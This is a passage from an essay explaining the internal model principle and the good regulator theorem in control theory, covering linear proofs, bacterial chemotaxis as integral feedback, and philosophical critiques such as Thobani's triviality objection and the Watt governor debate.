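| Proportional, gain 9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Integral, gain 4 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Resonant, 4s/(s² + 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |

The resonant controller does nothing about a constant disturbance, and it leaves an error of 0.05 if the true frequency is 1.1. Each zero in the table occurs because the controller's dynamics match those of the disturbance. A controller with no internal dynamics can achieve an error of 0.1, so the argument for an internal model applies only when the error must be exactly zero.

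One controller can contain several models. The course chapter *Output regulation and internal model principle* opens with a plant that has to follow a sine wave while an unknown constant force pushes on it. The exosystem includes both the target and the disturbance, so the controller needs an oscillator for the sine wave and an integrator for the constant force. In the room example, adding an integrator of gain 1 to the resonant controller removes constant disturbances as well as those of frequency 1.

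### Robustness and the need for a copy

There is an easier way to get zero error. If a sensor measures d, the controller can simply output u = −d, and the plant's equation becomes x′ = −x. The error dies away whether the disturbance is constant, sinusoidal or completely irregular. This feedforward controller contains no copy of anything that generates d, so perfect regulation can't by itself require an internal model. (By the 1970 definition the same controller is a model of the disturbance, because its output is a function of d.)

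But suppose the actuator is 5% weaker than labeled. The plant then receives −0.95d, and a constant disturbance of 1 leaves a permanent error of 0.05. The controller can't correct this error because it never measures x. With the same weak actuator, the integrator settles at a slightly higher total and the error returns to zero. The error would also return to zero if the actuator had half its labeled strength or the room lost heat twice as fast.

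A short calculation shows why only an internal model can do this. Let b be the strength of the actuator, with b = 1 as the nominal value, and allow the controller to use both kinds of information, so that u = −Fd − Cx. F is whatever it does with the measured disturbance and C is whatever it does with the error. Solving the plant's equation gives

x = (1 − bF) d / (s + 1 + bC).

The error vanishes at the frequency of the disturbance only if the numerator of this fraction is zero or the denominator is infinite. The numerator is zero for at most one actuator strength, b = 1/F, so for the error to vanish over a range of strengths, C must be infinite at that frequency. C must then contain an integrator if the disturbance is constant, or an oscillator of frequency 1 if it is sin(t). Feedback is also necessary, since without it C is zero.

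So the need for an internal model comes mostly from the demand for robustness, which applies only to part of the loop. Sontag, in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, stresses that the plant may vary but "most definitely not the controller". An oscillator tuned to the wrong frequency leaves an error for the same reason that a mislabelled actuator spoils feedforward. The engineer no longer needs to know the plant exactly but does need to know exactly how the disturbance behaves. Bin and colleagues recount that control theorists have developed adaptive controllers for uncertain exosystems since the mid-1990s.

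The engineer still has to know enough about the plant to keep the loop stable. If the actuator worked backwards, with b negative, the integrator would drive the temperature steadily further from the setpoint. But nothing in the finished integrator represents how fast the room loses heat.

### A proof without robustness

Sontag proves a version that assumes neither robustness nor a controller separate from the plant. In the linear case the proof takes a few lines of algebra. Write the response of the whole closed loop, from disturbance to error, as a fraction p/q, where p and q are polynomials in s. A persistent disturbance disappears from the error only if p is zero at the frequency of that disturbance. Now divide q by p, which gives q = ap + b with a remainder b (no longer the actuator's strength). The equation x = (p/q)d can then be rearranged as

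x = (1/a)(d − (b/p) x).

This describes a feedback loop in which a component b/p acts on the error. Because p is in the denominator, the component's response is infinite wherever p is zero, so the component can generate the disturbances that the system cancels.

For the room with its integrator, the closed loop is s/(s² + s + 4). Dividing s² + s + 4 by s gives s + 1 with remainder 4, so 1/a is 1/(s + 1), the room, and b/p is 4/s, the integrator. The division separates the controller from the plant using only the closed loop. With the resonant controller, the same method recovers 4s/(s² + 1).

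The division fails if p is zero everywhere, as in perfect feedforward, where the disturbance has no effect on x. Sontag excludes these cases by requiring "signal detection", which means that sudden changes in the disturbance must affect the outcome. Some condition like this is necessary, because a system that always outputs zero has no error and needs no model. Critics have built similar counterexamples using rocks and clocks. An engineer would want a car's suspension to absorb bumps completely, but an animal often has to notice a change before getting used to it.

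### Several outputs, and plants that aren't linear

"Suitably reduplicated" refers to plants with more than one output to control. *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation* (2014) shows that a stabilising controller is robust exactly when it contains p copies of the exosystem, where p is the number of independent outputs. A controller that keeps three rooms at a steady temperature despite the daily weather needs three 24-hour oscillators. One oscillator would be enough if the rooms always needed heat in fixed proportions, but a change in the plant can alter those proportions, so each room's heating must be able to adjust separately.

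*Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) restates the principle as a necessary and sufficient condition in which the controller has to copy only the "unstable" part of the outside signals, meaning the part that doesn't die away on its own. Its proof of necessity uses only signals for the plant to follow, so a controller needs the internal model even if there are no disturbances.

Nonlinear plants complicate the idea of a copy. Suppose the disturbance enters the room's equation as d³ instead of d. To cancel it, the controller has to output −sin³(t), a mixture of sine waves at frequencies 1 and 3. A copy of the exosystem produces only the wave at frequency 1. According to Bin and colleagues, control theorists realised in the 1990s that the controller must reproduce the input the plant needs for zero error, which depends on both the plant and the outside world. For linear plants, the needed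 input always has the same frequencies as the disturbance, so the distinction didn't arise.

Exact robustness may also be too strict a requirement for nonlinear plants. Bin and colleagues report a proof that no controller with finitely many internal variables can keep the error at zero if the plant may change in arbitrary ways. They call requiring zero error in this setting "often quite idealistic" and recommend designs that are approximate but robust. A model was necessary because the error had to be exactly zero, so it is much less clear what an approximate design must contain.

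### The version for plain sets and functions

The linear theorem relies on polynomials and frequencies. *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle* (Wonham, 1976) proves a similar result without them, for abstract machines that move from one state to the next. The 2018 note simplifies this result further.

For example, suppose the room loses 3 kilowatts at night, 2 in the morning, 1 in the afternoon and 2 in the evening. The heater has a dial with four positions that supply 3, 2, 1 and 2 kilowatts in that order. At the end of each of the day's four phases, the dial moves on one position if the temperature was right and stays put if it was wrong. Wherever the dial starts, within a day the heater's output matches the heat loss and continues to match it in every later phase.

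Wonham describes the whole set-up, weather, heater and room together, by a state x and a function α that gives the next state. Another function γ picks out the controller's part of the state, here the position of the dial. K is the set of states in which the temperature is right. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- Internal stability: from any starting point, the whole set-up settles into a pattern in which each state of the exosystem goes with exactly one overall state.
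- Perfect regulation: every state in this pattern belongs to K.
- Error feedback: as long as x is in K, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
- Exosystem detectability: any two different states of the exosystem lead, sooner or later, to different states of the controller.

Engineers describe the controller in the third assumption as driven by error because the error is its only input. When the error is zero, the controller receives nothing from the outside world and runs by itself, as the assumption requires.

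Three conclusions follow. While regulation is perfect, exactly one rule, αC, takes each controller state to the next. This rule copies the exosystem, in the sense that moving the whole system forward one step and then reading the controller's state gives the same result as reading the controller's state and then applying αC. The copy is faithful because no two exosystem states share a controller state.

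The proof of the first conclusion defines αC(c), for any controller state c, as γ(α(x)), where x is any overall state in K whose controller state is c. Error feedback guarantees that every such x gives the same result. The copying follows because the settled pattern lies inside K, where the rule applies. For faithfulness, if two different exosystem states went with the same controller state, then by error feedback the controller states would also match at every later step, which contradicts detectability.

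The dial shows what the theorem adds to a mapping from situations to responses. The heater has only three power levels, and Conant and Ashby would accept a table that assigns one of them to each phase. But a dial with only three positions could not run unaided, because 2 kilowatts is followed by 1 in the morning and by 3 in the evening. The controller needs two internal states that both produce 2 kilowatts, and the past determines which one it is in.

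A reader of the explainer *The Internal Model Principle*, which shares its title with Baez's post, complained that the theorem seemed to assume its conclusion. The explainer's author replied, "That sounds about right", and added that the interesting part is Wonham's claim that real controllers satisfy the assumptions. The complaint is fair, since the proof takes three steps and has no hidden difficulty. It has less force against the linear theorem, where the need for an oscillator is derived from the algebra rather than assumed.

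Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, doubt that the assumptions hold as widely as Wonham suggests. A controller often has to keep the outcome within a margin despite noise. If the room may be anywhere between 19 and 25 °C and there are constant random draughts, the heater must keep reacting even while the temperature is acceptable. It never runs by itself, so the error feedback assumption fails.

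Baltieri and colleagues also find it hard to motivate the assumption that each exosystem state goes with exactly one overall state. Suppose the heater has a lamp that blinks independently of the weather. The lamp will sometimes be on and sometimes off at the same phase of the weather, so the assumption fails even though the heater still keeps the room comfortable. Without the assumption, they can still prove that the controller models the whole system of environment, plant and controller. That result is much weaker, since anything that runs by itself inside a larger system reflects that system to some extent.

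### Deriving feedback from robustness

So far the abstract theorem has assumed error feedback. Wonham also asserts that robust perfect regulation implies error feedback. The set-up now has adjustable parameters, and internal stability, perfect regulation and detectability must hold at every setting.

The integrator illustrates the argument. A running total of 0.25 balances a disturbance of 1 when the actuator is at full strength, and a disturbance of 0.5 when it is at half strength. Changing the plant has paired the same controller state with a different outside state, and in both cases the controller should hold its value. Wonham assumes "rich parameter perturbation", meaning that as the parameters vary, each controller state gets paired with every possible state of the exosystem and the plant. The controller's next state is the same in all these pairings, so it can depend only on the controller's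 present state. This is the definition of error feedback, and the internal model then follows as before.

This is a strong assumption, and Wonham calls it crucial. An actuator that might be 5% too weak or too strong doesn't pair each controller state with every possible disturbance. Small variations are enough in the linear theory because a linear function that is constant over a small range is constant everywhere. A general function on a set lacks this property, so the abstract version needs the whole range.

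### Was error feedback really inferior?

Conant and Ashby dismissed error feedback, but under the internal model principle it is indispensable and its final error is zero. Both conclusions can be right because they rest on different measures of success.

If a disturbance of size 1 suddenly hits the room with the integrator, the temperature gap rises to about 0.36, swings back past zero and fades away. Conant and Ashby would count that excursion because their entropy covers everything that happens to the outcome, whereas Francis and Wonham look only at the error that remains in the long run. When a new, unpredictable disturbance arrives every few minutes, the gap never settles, and the integrator keeps making errors that a good feedforward controller would avoid.

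Error feedback is inferior for a regulator without memory, like the one in the 1970 theorem, because a zero error always produces the same output, and one output can't cancel disturbances of different sizes. The integrator avoids this problem by accumulating past errors. Conant and Ashby said that feedback always leaves some variation. This is true while the error is approaching zero, but a controller with memory can eventually reach zero error.

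Engineers often combine feedforward and feedback. When a feedforward controller measures the disturbance and cancels most of it through an actuator that is 5% too weak, and a feedback integrator removes the remaining error, the temperature gap peaks at about 0.018 instead of 0.36 and then goes to zero.

### Exact adaptation in bacteria

The best-known biological case is how *Escherichia coli* finds food. The bacterium swims straight for about a second, tumbles for about a tenth of a second, and then swims off in a random new direction. It is too small to compare concentrations at its two ends, so it compares them over time and tumbles less often when an attractant is increasing. The course chapter *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway* explains that after a sudden rise in attractant, the tumbling rate drops at once and then returns to its old value over several minutes, while the attractant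 is still there. This exact adaptation works over five orders of magnitude of concentration. Without it, a cell's sensors would stay saturated in rich surroundings.

In control terms, the attractant is the disturbance and the activity of the cell's receptors is the outcome. If activity robustly returns to exactly its baseline after any constant change in attractant, the principle predicts an integrator somewhere in the cell.

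Biochemists already knew that adaptation involves methylation, the attachment of small chemical groups to the receptors, which makes them more active. An enzyme called CheR adds the groups and another called CheB removes them. Earlier models got exact adaptation by choosing reaction rates that happened to balance. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a mechanism that needs no such tuning. CheR works at a constant rate, and CheB acts only on active receptors. The amount of methylation M then changes according to

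M′ = V_R − V_B A/(K + A),

where A is the receptors' activity, V_R and V_B are the two enzymes' maximum rates, and K is a constant. Methylation stops changing only when A = K V_R/(V_B − V_R), and the attractant doesn't appear in that formula. If activity is below this level, methylation builds up and raises it, and if activity is too high the reverse happens. Methylation therefore does the job of the running total η in the heated room.

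Barkai and Leibler simulated a fuller model, generating 6,157 versions of a reference system with altered reaction rates and enzyme concentrations. When they randomly changed every parameter by a factor of two, more than 80% of the resulting systems still came within 15% of perfect adaptation. Adaptation times varied a great deal. The baseline should vary too because, according to the formula for A, it depends on the enzymes.

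Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) checked these predictions in living cells. They engineered bacteria in which a chemical inducer controlled the amount of CheR, and filmed the cells tumbling before and after adding a saturating dose of attractant. The course chapter lists values read off their graphs. As CheR increased from 0.4 to 5.7 times its normal amount, the time to adapt fell from 22 minutes to 1 and the baseline tumbling rate rose from 0.19 to 0.65 per second. But the precision of adaptation, where 1 is a perfect return to baseline, stayed between 0.82 and 1.16 with no clear trend. According to the chapter, CheR varied over about two orders of magnitude, though the listed points cover a factor of about fifteen.

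In 2000, Yi, Huang and colleagues linked the mechanism to engineering by identifying it as integral feedback in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*. Bin and colleagues describe it the same way, with methylation as the memory and the gap between actual and baseline activity as the error.

Sontag's theorem applies here, rather than Francis and Wonham's, because nobody can say which part of a bacterium is the plant and which is the controller. Robustness in Francis and Wonham's sense would also mean that the cell still adapts after arbitrary direct links are added from the attractant to the motors, which would be very hard to test. Sontag applied the signal-detection version to a published model of *E. coli* and found that the total number of receptors, bound and unbound, integrates the error. Sontag concedes that the theorem wasn't needed once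 the model's equations were available, since the integrator could be read directly from them.

An integrator can be much harder to spot. Biologists often find circuits in which an input promotes a product y and also, more slowly, a substance x that holds it back:

x′ = αu − δx, y′ = βu/x − γy.

They call this an incoherent feedforward loop, and nothing in it seems to measure an error. Yet for any constant input u, y returns to βδ/(αγ). Bin and colleagues show that the combination z = αy − β log x obeys z′ = βδ − αγy, so z rises when y is below its final value and falls when it is above. The loop therefore does contain an integrator driven by the error, but it is a combination of two concentrations rather than a separate component. This makes the principle more general but less informative, because an experimenter who looks for a single molecule acting as the integrator may not find one. Whether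 z should be called a model is a separate question, and sceptics doubt that even an ordinary integrator should be.

Bioengineers have also used the principle to build a regulator. In the antithetic controller that Bin and colleagues describe, a cell makes one molecule at a fixed rate and another at a rate that depends on the output, and the two destroy each other in pairs. The difference between their numbers integrates the error. Researchers have made this controller work in living *E. coli*.

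The chemotaxis studies provide good evidence for an integrator in this bacterium, but most of that evidence is biochemical. Measurements that scatter by nearly 20% can't show that an error is exactly zero. If the integrator in the heated room leaked 1% of its total per unit of time, it would leave an error of 0.0025, too small for any experiment of this kind to detect. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that strictly perfect adaptation may be extremely rare in cells, and that near-perfect adaptation may serve them well enough. If so, the theorem's premise is false for most cells, and researchers have to examine the cells themselves to find out whether they contain something close to an integrator.

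The same caution applies to brains, where "internal model" usually means a model of the plant. Bin and colleagues review evidence that people and animals predict the effects of their own movements. In one experiment, people kept a virtual upside-down pendulum balanced through half-second blackouts of the display, which suggests that they were relying on an estimate of its position. The usual argument for such models is that nerves are slow. A dragonfly that catches its prey within 150 milliseconds doesn't have time to see every error before correcting it. Bin and colleagues place these models outside the internal model principle, which requires a copy only of what drives the disturbances or moves the target.

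## Critics: the theorems count too many things as models

Scientists who study minds and robots have cited the two theorems to support much stronger claims than either proves. In *Navigating Into the Future or Driven by the Past* (2013), Seligman, Railton and colleagues argue that people and animals choose what to do by representing possible futures. They write that the good regulator theorem "suggests" that a brain must build and use a model of its environment to regulate its dealings with that environment well. On their account, this model includes conditionals about how likely a given action is to have a given outcome in given circumstances. In *The Computational Origin of Representation* (2021), the cognitive scientist Piantadosi writes that Conant and Ashby showed that a system that controls another well must have an isomorphism of it. *TEVSER* (2026) uses the good regulator theorem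 as a central basis for its theory of how organisms represent themselves, and defines an organism's self-representation as the complete set of its regulators' models.

The philosopher Imran Thobani found both theorems in a 2020 robotics paper by Atkeson that advises new graduate students. Atkeson cites them as showing that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model. Thobani also lists papers on emotion, consciousness and the sensory cortex that cite one or both theorems.

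Conant and Ashby claimed that a regulator must *be* a model, but in these later works it must contain, build or use one. The 1970 proof has nothing close to the conditionals that Seligman and colleagues want. A heater that supplies two kilowatts whenever the room is losing two satisfies the theorem, but nothing in the heater represents what would happen if the room were losing three. Thobani describes Seligman and colleagues as treating the theorem as proof, but their own word was "suggests", and most of their case rests on experiments with animals.

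Engineers' opinions vary too. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) calls the internal model principle "a pillar of control theory", but describes a significant gap between what control theorists and neuroscientists mean by an internal model. In *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a graduate student reports asking a friend and a teacher in engineering at the University of Illinois, where Conant and Ashby had worked, about the principle. Neither recognised it, though the student admits the sample was skewed.

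### A putter that can't miss

In a 2024 article in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, Thobani argues that both theorems are open to a triviality objection, which attacks a definition by showing that it covers many cases nobody would want to include. People who accept the objection can look for a better definition, give up the concept, or decide that it covers far more than they had thought. Thobani looks for a better definition. Virgo and colleagues accept the broad one and grant that, by their own theorem, even a doorstop has a model, though a trivial one.

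Thobani's example for the 1970 theorem is a golfer on a green that slopes so that any putter angle from 60 to 120 degrees puts the ball in the hole. S is the position of the hole, R is the angle of the putter, and Z is whether the ball goes in. Every policy is optimal, and the simplest is to hold the putter at one arbitrary angle, say 63 degrees. Because any constant is trivially a function of the hole's position, the putter counts as a model of where the hole is.

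The heater that never comes on had the same structure, but the occupants stayed cold. This golfer gets exactly the outcome golfers want, so the problem can't come from using entropy to measure success.

A defender might object that the putter doesn't regulate anything, since the ball would go in whatever the golfer did. But requiring a regulator to affect the outcome wouldn't help much, because the heater fixed at two kilowatts would still qualify. Its constant output keeps the temperature steady in a room that always loses two kilowatts.

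### The suspension spring

Under the abstract version of the internal model principle, a model must be more than a mapping. Each state of the exosystem must correspond to a different state of the controller, and the controller's states must follow one another by a fixed rule. Thobani argues that a bicycle's suspension spring meets both requirements. The exosystem is the ground under the front wheel, described by its height and how much that height is about to change. The plant is the bicycle's frame, and the controller is the spring, described by its length and the change in its length. Regulation counts as perfect whenever the ground is level, because the frame then isn't moving up or down.

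The ground must also follow a fixed rule, so Thobani stipulates that each rise is half the one before, until a rise falls below 0.1, after which the ground is flat. A slope that starts with a rise of 0.8 goes through heights of 0, 0.8, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.55. If each height compresses the spring by a different amount, the spring's states match the ground's one to one, and they follow a fixed rule because the ground does. Thobani also checks that the theorem's four assumptions hold.

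The physics of this example is doubtful. A spring carries the same weight on a high road as on a low one, so its length should return to the same value whenever the ground is level. A boat on a regular tide illustrates the same point without this problem. Here the outcome is the height of the deck above the water, and the controller's state is the position and speed of the hull. If the boat rides up and down with the water, each state of the tide corresponds to one state of the hull, and the hull's present state determines its next state.

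Thobani gives two reasons for denying that the spring is a model of the ground. First, the spring doesn't use the correspondence between its length and the ground's height to predict anything, since the correspondence is only a by-product of the ground pushing on it. Second, a person could work out the ground's present height from the spring's length, but not what the ground will do next. The spring carries information about the ground only while the ground is acting on it, just as a boat tracks the tide only while it is in the water.

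The spring and the boat qualify because the theorem's definition of error feedback requires only that the controller's present state determine its next state during perfect regulation. An engineer's controller meets this condition by running on its own, while the boat meets it because the sea moves the hull constantly and regularly.

### A rock that tracks the waves

An obvious repair is to require that the exosystem have no causal effect on the controller during perfect regulation. This would exclude the spring and the boat. Thobani replies that people who apply the theorem to brains would then have to check whether brains meet this condition, which they don't do now. A brain takes in sensory information even when everything is going well, so it probably doesn't meet the condition. Thobani's more serious objection is that some things meet the condition and still aren't models.

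Imagine a radioactive rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. Its emissions serve as a clock that is in a different state at every moment. At time 0 a wave hits the rock. A high wave flings it up the beach, while a low wave pulls it down to the seabed, and later waves have no effect on it in either place. The rock's state consists of its clock reading and its resting place.

| Time | Wave, if the first was high | Rock | Wave, if the first was low | Rock |
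|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | high | 0, beach | low | 0, seabed |
| 1 | low | 1, beach | high | 1, seabed |
| 2 | high | 2, beach | low | 2, seabed |
| 3 | low | 3, beach | high | 3, seabed |

The waves have only two states and the rock never repeats one, so Thobani sorts the rock's states into two groups. Group A contains every rock state that occurs with a high wave, meaning "beach" at even times and "seabed" at odd times. Group B contains the rest, which occur with low waves. The rock moves from A to B and back by a fixed rule. Described this way, it is a one-to-one copy of the waves, although they haven't touched it since time 0.

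The same method works for any exosystem that follows a fixed rule, provided that each starting state of the exosystem leaves the rock in a different place. The rock's resting place and the clock together determine the exosystem's present state, because they give its starting state and the time elapsed since then. Anyone can then group the rock's states by the exosystem state they determine. Thobani's regrouping resembles one that David Chalmers discussed in a 1996 paper on whether a rock implements every possible computation.

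Thobani thinks no one could consult the rock to find out how high the waves are. The definition of the groups refers to the waves, so a person would have to look at the waves first, and a list of each group's members would be infinitely long. But in this example the groups also have a short description. Someone with a radiation counter could check whether the time is even or odd and where the rock is lying. The person would be doing most of the predicting, though, and the rock would supply only the time and a record of the first wave. With a more complicated exosystem, simulating the exosystem might be the only way to sort the rock's states.

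Wonham's first assumption offers a better defence. Wonham requires the whole set-up to settle into the right pattern from any starting point, whereas Thobani takes the assumption to require only that the exosystem's state determine the controller's. The rock fails Wonham's stronger condition because, if its clock had been one step ahead when the first wave arrived, it would have stayed out of step with the waves for ever.

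That condition and the causal repair together exclude both the boat and the rock. They still admit a clock that runs by itself and uses a radio signal to correct its errors, but it seems much more reasonable to call this a model, at least of the time. Thobani could answer that the theorem's definition of a model doesn't mention starting points, so it remains too broad. But any controller the theorem covers has to satisfy the assumptions as well as the definition, so it makes more sense to judge them together.

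### What would count as a genuine model

Thobani argues that the theorems count too many things as models because mappings between two systems are easy to find. In a genuine model, an agent uses some variables as predictions about others in the target system, and the match between them helps explain why the agent succeeds at a task. Whether something is a model therefore depends partly on who or what is using it. For example, a rock could be a model for a person who had a way to read it, but not for itself.

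In one sense the bicycle does use the spring's changing length, since a spring that never shortened wouldn't absorb any bumps. Thobani therefore has to say that the bicycle doesn't use the length *as a prediction*. The difference is clearer if a model must also be able to run offline, without input from the thing it models, a requirement the philosopher Rick Grush discussed in 1997. The spring can't do this. Thobani mentions the requirement as a possible addition and suggests that a limited ability to run offline might be enough. Requiring complete independence would exclude any controller with error feedback, since such a controller receives information from outside whenever something goes wrong.

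Seligman and colleagues describe animals that seem to meet both requirements. When a rat reaches the fork in a maze, activity in its neural map spreads down one arm and then the other before the rat turns, and the pattern predicts its choice. During REM sleep, rats reactivate the maps they formed in training, and the maps begin to include shortcuts through places the animals have never visited. This is much better evidence of a model than the good regulator theorem could provide, because it comes from recordings of the brain.

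Enactivists, who explain cognition more through what an organism does than through representations inside it, won't accept Thobani's proposal. Thobani cites a 2020 paper by Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston that interprets the good regulator theorem as locating the model in the controller's dynamics, including its actions. Thobani replies that enactivists then need another way to avoid triviality. Also, the usual reason for wanting an internal model is that it lets an organism consider an action's consequences without performing it, and a model that consists partly of the organism's actions can't do that.

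### Two clocks, and Harwood's other objections

Alfred Harwood, who wrote the explainer *The Internal Model Principle*, studied the abstract theorem hoping to turn it into a selection theorem, which would show that an effective optimiser must contain a world model. In 2025 Harwood accepted that the proof was correct and liked that its notion of a model covers how the environment changes as well as what state it is in, but found seven ways the theorem would have to improve.

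One objection is that the match between controller and environment needn't involve any causal link. If a clock in Aberystwyth and a clock in Brighton both keep good time, each is a model of the other by the theorem's definition. But if someone smashes the Brighton clock, the Aberystwyth clock keeps running as before, whereas an agent's world model ought to change when the world does. Piantadosi explains isomorphism with a very similar example, two hands of a clock that each take 60 steps and start again. Like the rock, the two clocks fail Wonham's condition about starting points, since a clock that begins an hour slow stays an hour slow.

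The spring has almost the opposite problem, because it tracks the ground only through an unbroken causal link. A useful model probably has to run by itself between observations and change when an observation contradicts it.

The clocks don't act on each other either, and the theorem doesn't require a controller to act on anything. It uses a single rule to describe how the controller and environment change together, and that rule need not include any influence of one on the other. Harwood wants the theorem to include the controller's actions explicitly and to have stricter conditions, so that Thobani's rock no longer meets them.

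The theorem also applies only while the set-up is in a good state. It doesn't cover how the controller reached that state or what it would do after a disturbance knocked the set-up out of it. Harwood would like a theorem about optimisation that allows for degrees of goodness, and expects that an agent that steers the world from bad states to good ones must model the bad ones too. That expectation may be too strong, because the heater with a four-position dial synchronises with the day's weather by staying put whenever the temperature is wrong, and needs no model of a cold room.

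Harwood's remaining objections, like one that Baltieri and colleagues raise, concern the assumption that a good controller runs by itself when the error is zero. Many controllers keep making small corrections, since in practice the error shrinks without quite reaching zero. Harwood doubts that a theorist can always round small errors down to zero, because in a chaotic system the neglected errors might grow. Randomness causes a bigger problem. If each wave on the beach were high or low by chance, nothing that ran by a fixed rule could stay in step with the waves.

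### Does the abstract theorem assume its conclusion?

Harwood largely accepted a reader's complaint that the abstract theorem assumes its conclusion, but pointed to Wonham's claim that real controllers satisfy the assumptions. Every valid proof draws its conclusion from its assumptions, so the complaint matters only if nobody can check the assumptions without already knowing the conclusion. Detectability is the hardest assumption to defend against this complaint. In *The Internal Model Principle*, Harwood treats it as a rule for labelling states, under which two outside states count as one if the difference between them never affects what the controller does. Relabelling the outside states this way makes any set-up satisfy the assumption. But if the controller never changes, the relabelled world has only one state, and the controller's single state copies it trivially. Harwood notes that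 this doesn't happen in every system. The heater's dial, for instance, has to distinguish four phases of the day.

### Why the linear theorem fares better

Most of these counterexamples don't apply to the linear theorem that engineers use. In that theorem, a controller's state consists of definite quantities, such as the running total in an integrator, and nobody may regroup them after looking at the disturbance. The controller also has to act, because its output is a term in the plant's equation, and the error has to vanish even when the plant's parameters change. Neither the rock nor the pair of clocks meets these conditions.

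The boat also fails as a counterexample, because it doesn't follow the tide perfectly. Water pushes a hull back up only when it is sitting too low, so the hull's depth varies very slightly as the tide speeds up and slows down. The hull's own dynamics contain no oscillator with the period of the tide, and by the linear theorem a controller without one can't keep the error at exactly zero.

Engineers can also check the linear theorem's assumptions. A wiring diagram shows whether the controller receives the error, and a test with a weaker actuator shows whether the error still goes to zero. Neither check involves looking for an oscillator, so engineers learn something new when they conclude that the controller must contain one.

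The result is also useful for design. Bin and colleagues give the example of the integrator in a PID controller, a standard industrial design that responds to the error, its running total and its rate of change. According to *Regulation without calibration*, the principle lets an engineer design the internal model and stabilise the loop separately.

Some of these controllers come close to meeting Thobani's requirements. The resonant controller that cancels a sinusoidal disturbance in the heated room can run offline. If someone cuts the wire from its temperature sensor once the error is zero, it keeps producing the right sine wave and the room stays steady. Its success also depends on the match with the disturbance, since retuning it to another frequency would bring the error back. An integrator passes the same tests, although at most it predicts that the disturbance will stay constant. Thobani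 might still deny that either controller represents anything, but they would be hard to dismiss on the same grounds as a rock.

Other objections apply equally to the linear and abstract theorems. Both require the exosystem to follow a fixed rule, which random disturbances don't do. The copy they require covers only what happens outside the controller while the error is zero. The resonant controller contains nothing about how the room would respond to a different heating schedule, so it can't compare two schedules as the rat seems to compare two arms of a maze.

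Bin and colleagues point out that biologists and neuroscientists, unlike engineers, use the internal model principle as a guide to what to look for in an organism. It can be a good guide for studying a cell that returns exactly to its baseline, but it offers little help to a psychologist who wants to know whether an animal imagines its options. Thobani would like someone to prove a new internal model principle for that purpose, one that specifies when an agent needs a model it can use.

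## Sceptics: many good controllers contain no model

Sceptics think much control needs no model of the kind Thobani has in mind. Richard Kennaway, who objected that the 1970 theorem doesn't cover room thermostats, argues in *Without models* that a controller can work without a model of what it controls and without measuring disturbances or predicting anything. He accepts that a controller can use a model but denies that it must.

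Kennaway defines a model as signals inside the controller that relate to each other as the corresponding things outside do, which is close to Craik's definition. A car's cruise control contains no such model. It subtracts the car's speed from the speed the driver chose, multiplies the difference by a constant and moves the accelerator accordingly. The engineer who picked the constant had to know how the engine responds, but no signal in the device corresponds to the slope of the road, the headwind or the weight of the passengers. The car still stays near the chosen speed.

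One of the post's exercises makes the same point about a thermostat that turns the heating on at 20 °C and off at 21. A candle next to the thermostat keeps it five degrees warmer than the room, so the room cools to 15 or 16 °C while the thermostat stays between 20 and 21. A controller with a model of the room might detect that the heater was running too little for the weather, but the thermostat only switches the heating according to its own temperature.

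Kennaway also built a simulated six-legged robot that walks over hills to find food. It contains 44 proportional controllers, which work like the cruise control, and no model of anything except its own geometry. People who watch it go round a hill still tend to think it planned the route.

These examples count against the title of the 1970 paper more than against its theorem. Kennaway thinks the theorem doesn't apply to anything in control theory, including controllers that do contain models. If so, a thermostat can't be a counterexample to the theorem, but the theorem can't show that a thermostat contains a model either.

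### The Watt governor

Philosophers know this argument through an older machine, James Watt's governor for the steam engine. A steam engine speeds up when its load drops or its fire burns hotter, and the governor corrects this. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. As the spindle turns faster, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage closes the valve that lets in steam.

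In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder compared this device with an imaginary computerised one that would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction, adjust the valve and repeat. The real governor has no such sequence of steps. The arms and the engine influence each other continuously, and equations for how they change together describe the whole device without reference to representations. Van Gelder thought that minds might work this way too. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998), he defended the idea that cognitive agents are dynamical systems as an open empirical alternative to the view that they are computers.

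The obvious objection is that the angle of the arms represents the speed. At a steady speed the two correspond exactly, according to

cos θ = g/(lω²),

where θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, l is their length, ω is the spindle's speed in radians per second and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Arms half a metre long that go round once a second settle at about 60 degrees. If the spindle turns 10% faster, they settle at about 66. Van Gelder replied that many things correlate without representing each other. A representation has to stand in for a state of affairs and so enable the system to behave appropriately towards it. The correspondence also holds only at a steady speed, because heavy arms take time to move.

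William Bechtel argued in 1998 that the arms meet van Gelder's own definition. The speed of a flywheel can't move a valve directly, so Watt needed a part that turned speed into something a linkage could use. A blogger who had long admired van Gelder's argument conceded in *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015) that Bechtel might be partly right.

Bechtel's claim is easy to check on the governor itself. If someone clamps the arms, the valve stays where it is whatever the engine does, so it does respond to the arms' angle. But that angle represents only one number, the engine's recent speed. Bechtel has found a representation, but not a model in Craik's sense, because nothing in the governor corresponds to the load, the fire or what the engine would do if the valve opened further. Kennaway similarly allows that the bent metal strip in a thermostat is a trivial, one-variable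 model of the temperature, and adds that a thermometer has the same model and controls nothing.

*Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020) goes further and writes down a model of the steam engine for the governor. It uses active inference, a theory that describes perception and action as ways of reducing prediction errors, to derive equations in which the governor reduces such errors. As the title suggests, the paper places the model in the observer's description rather than in the machine, which is physically the same whether or not it is described this way.

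The governor's simplicity does limit its accuracy. A heavier load needs more steam, so the valve must stay further open. This happens only if the arms sit lower, and they sit lower only when the engine turns more slowly. The engine therefore runs slightly slow for as long as the load lasts. In 1868 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell called devices like this "moderators" and kept the word "governor" for those that go on correcting until the error is gone. The internal model principle is about exact regulation, which Watt's device never achieves, so the device is not an exception to it.

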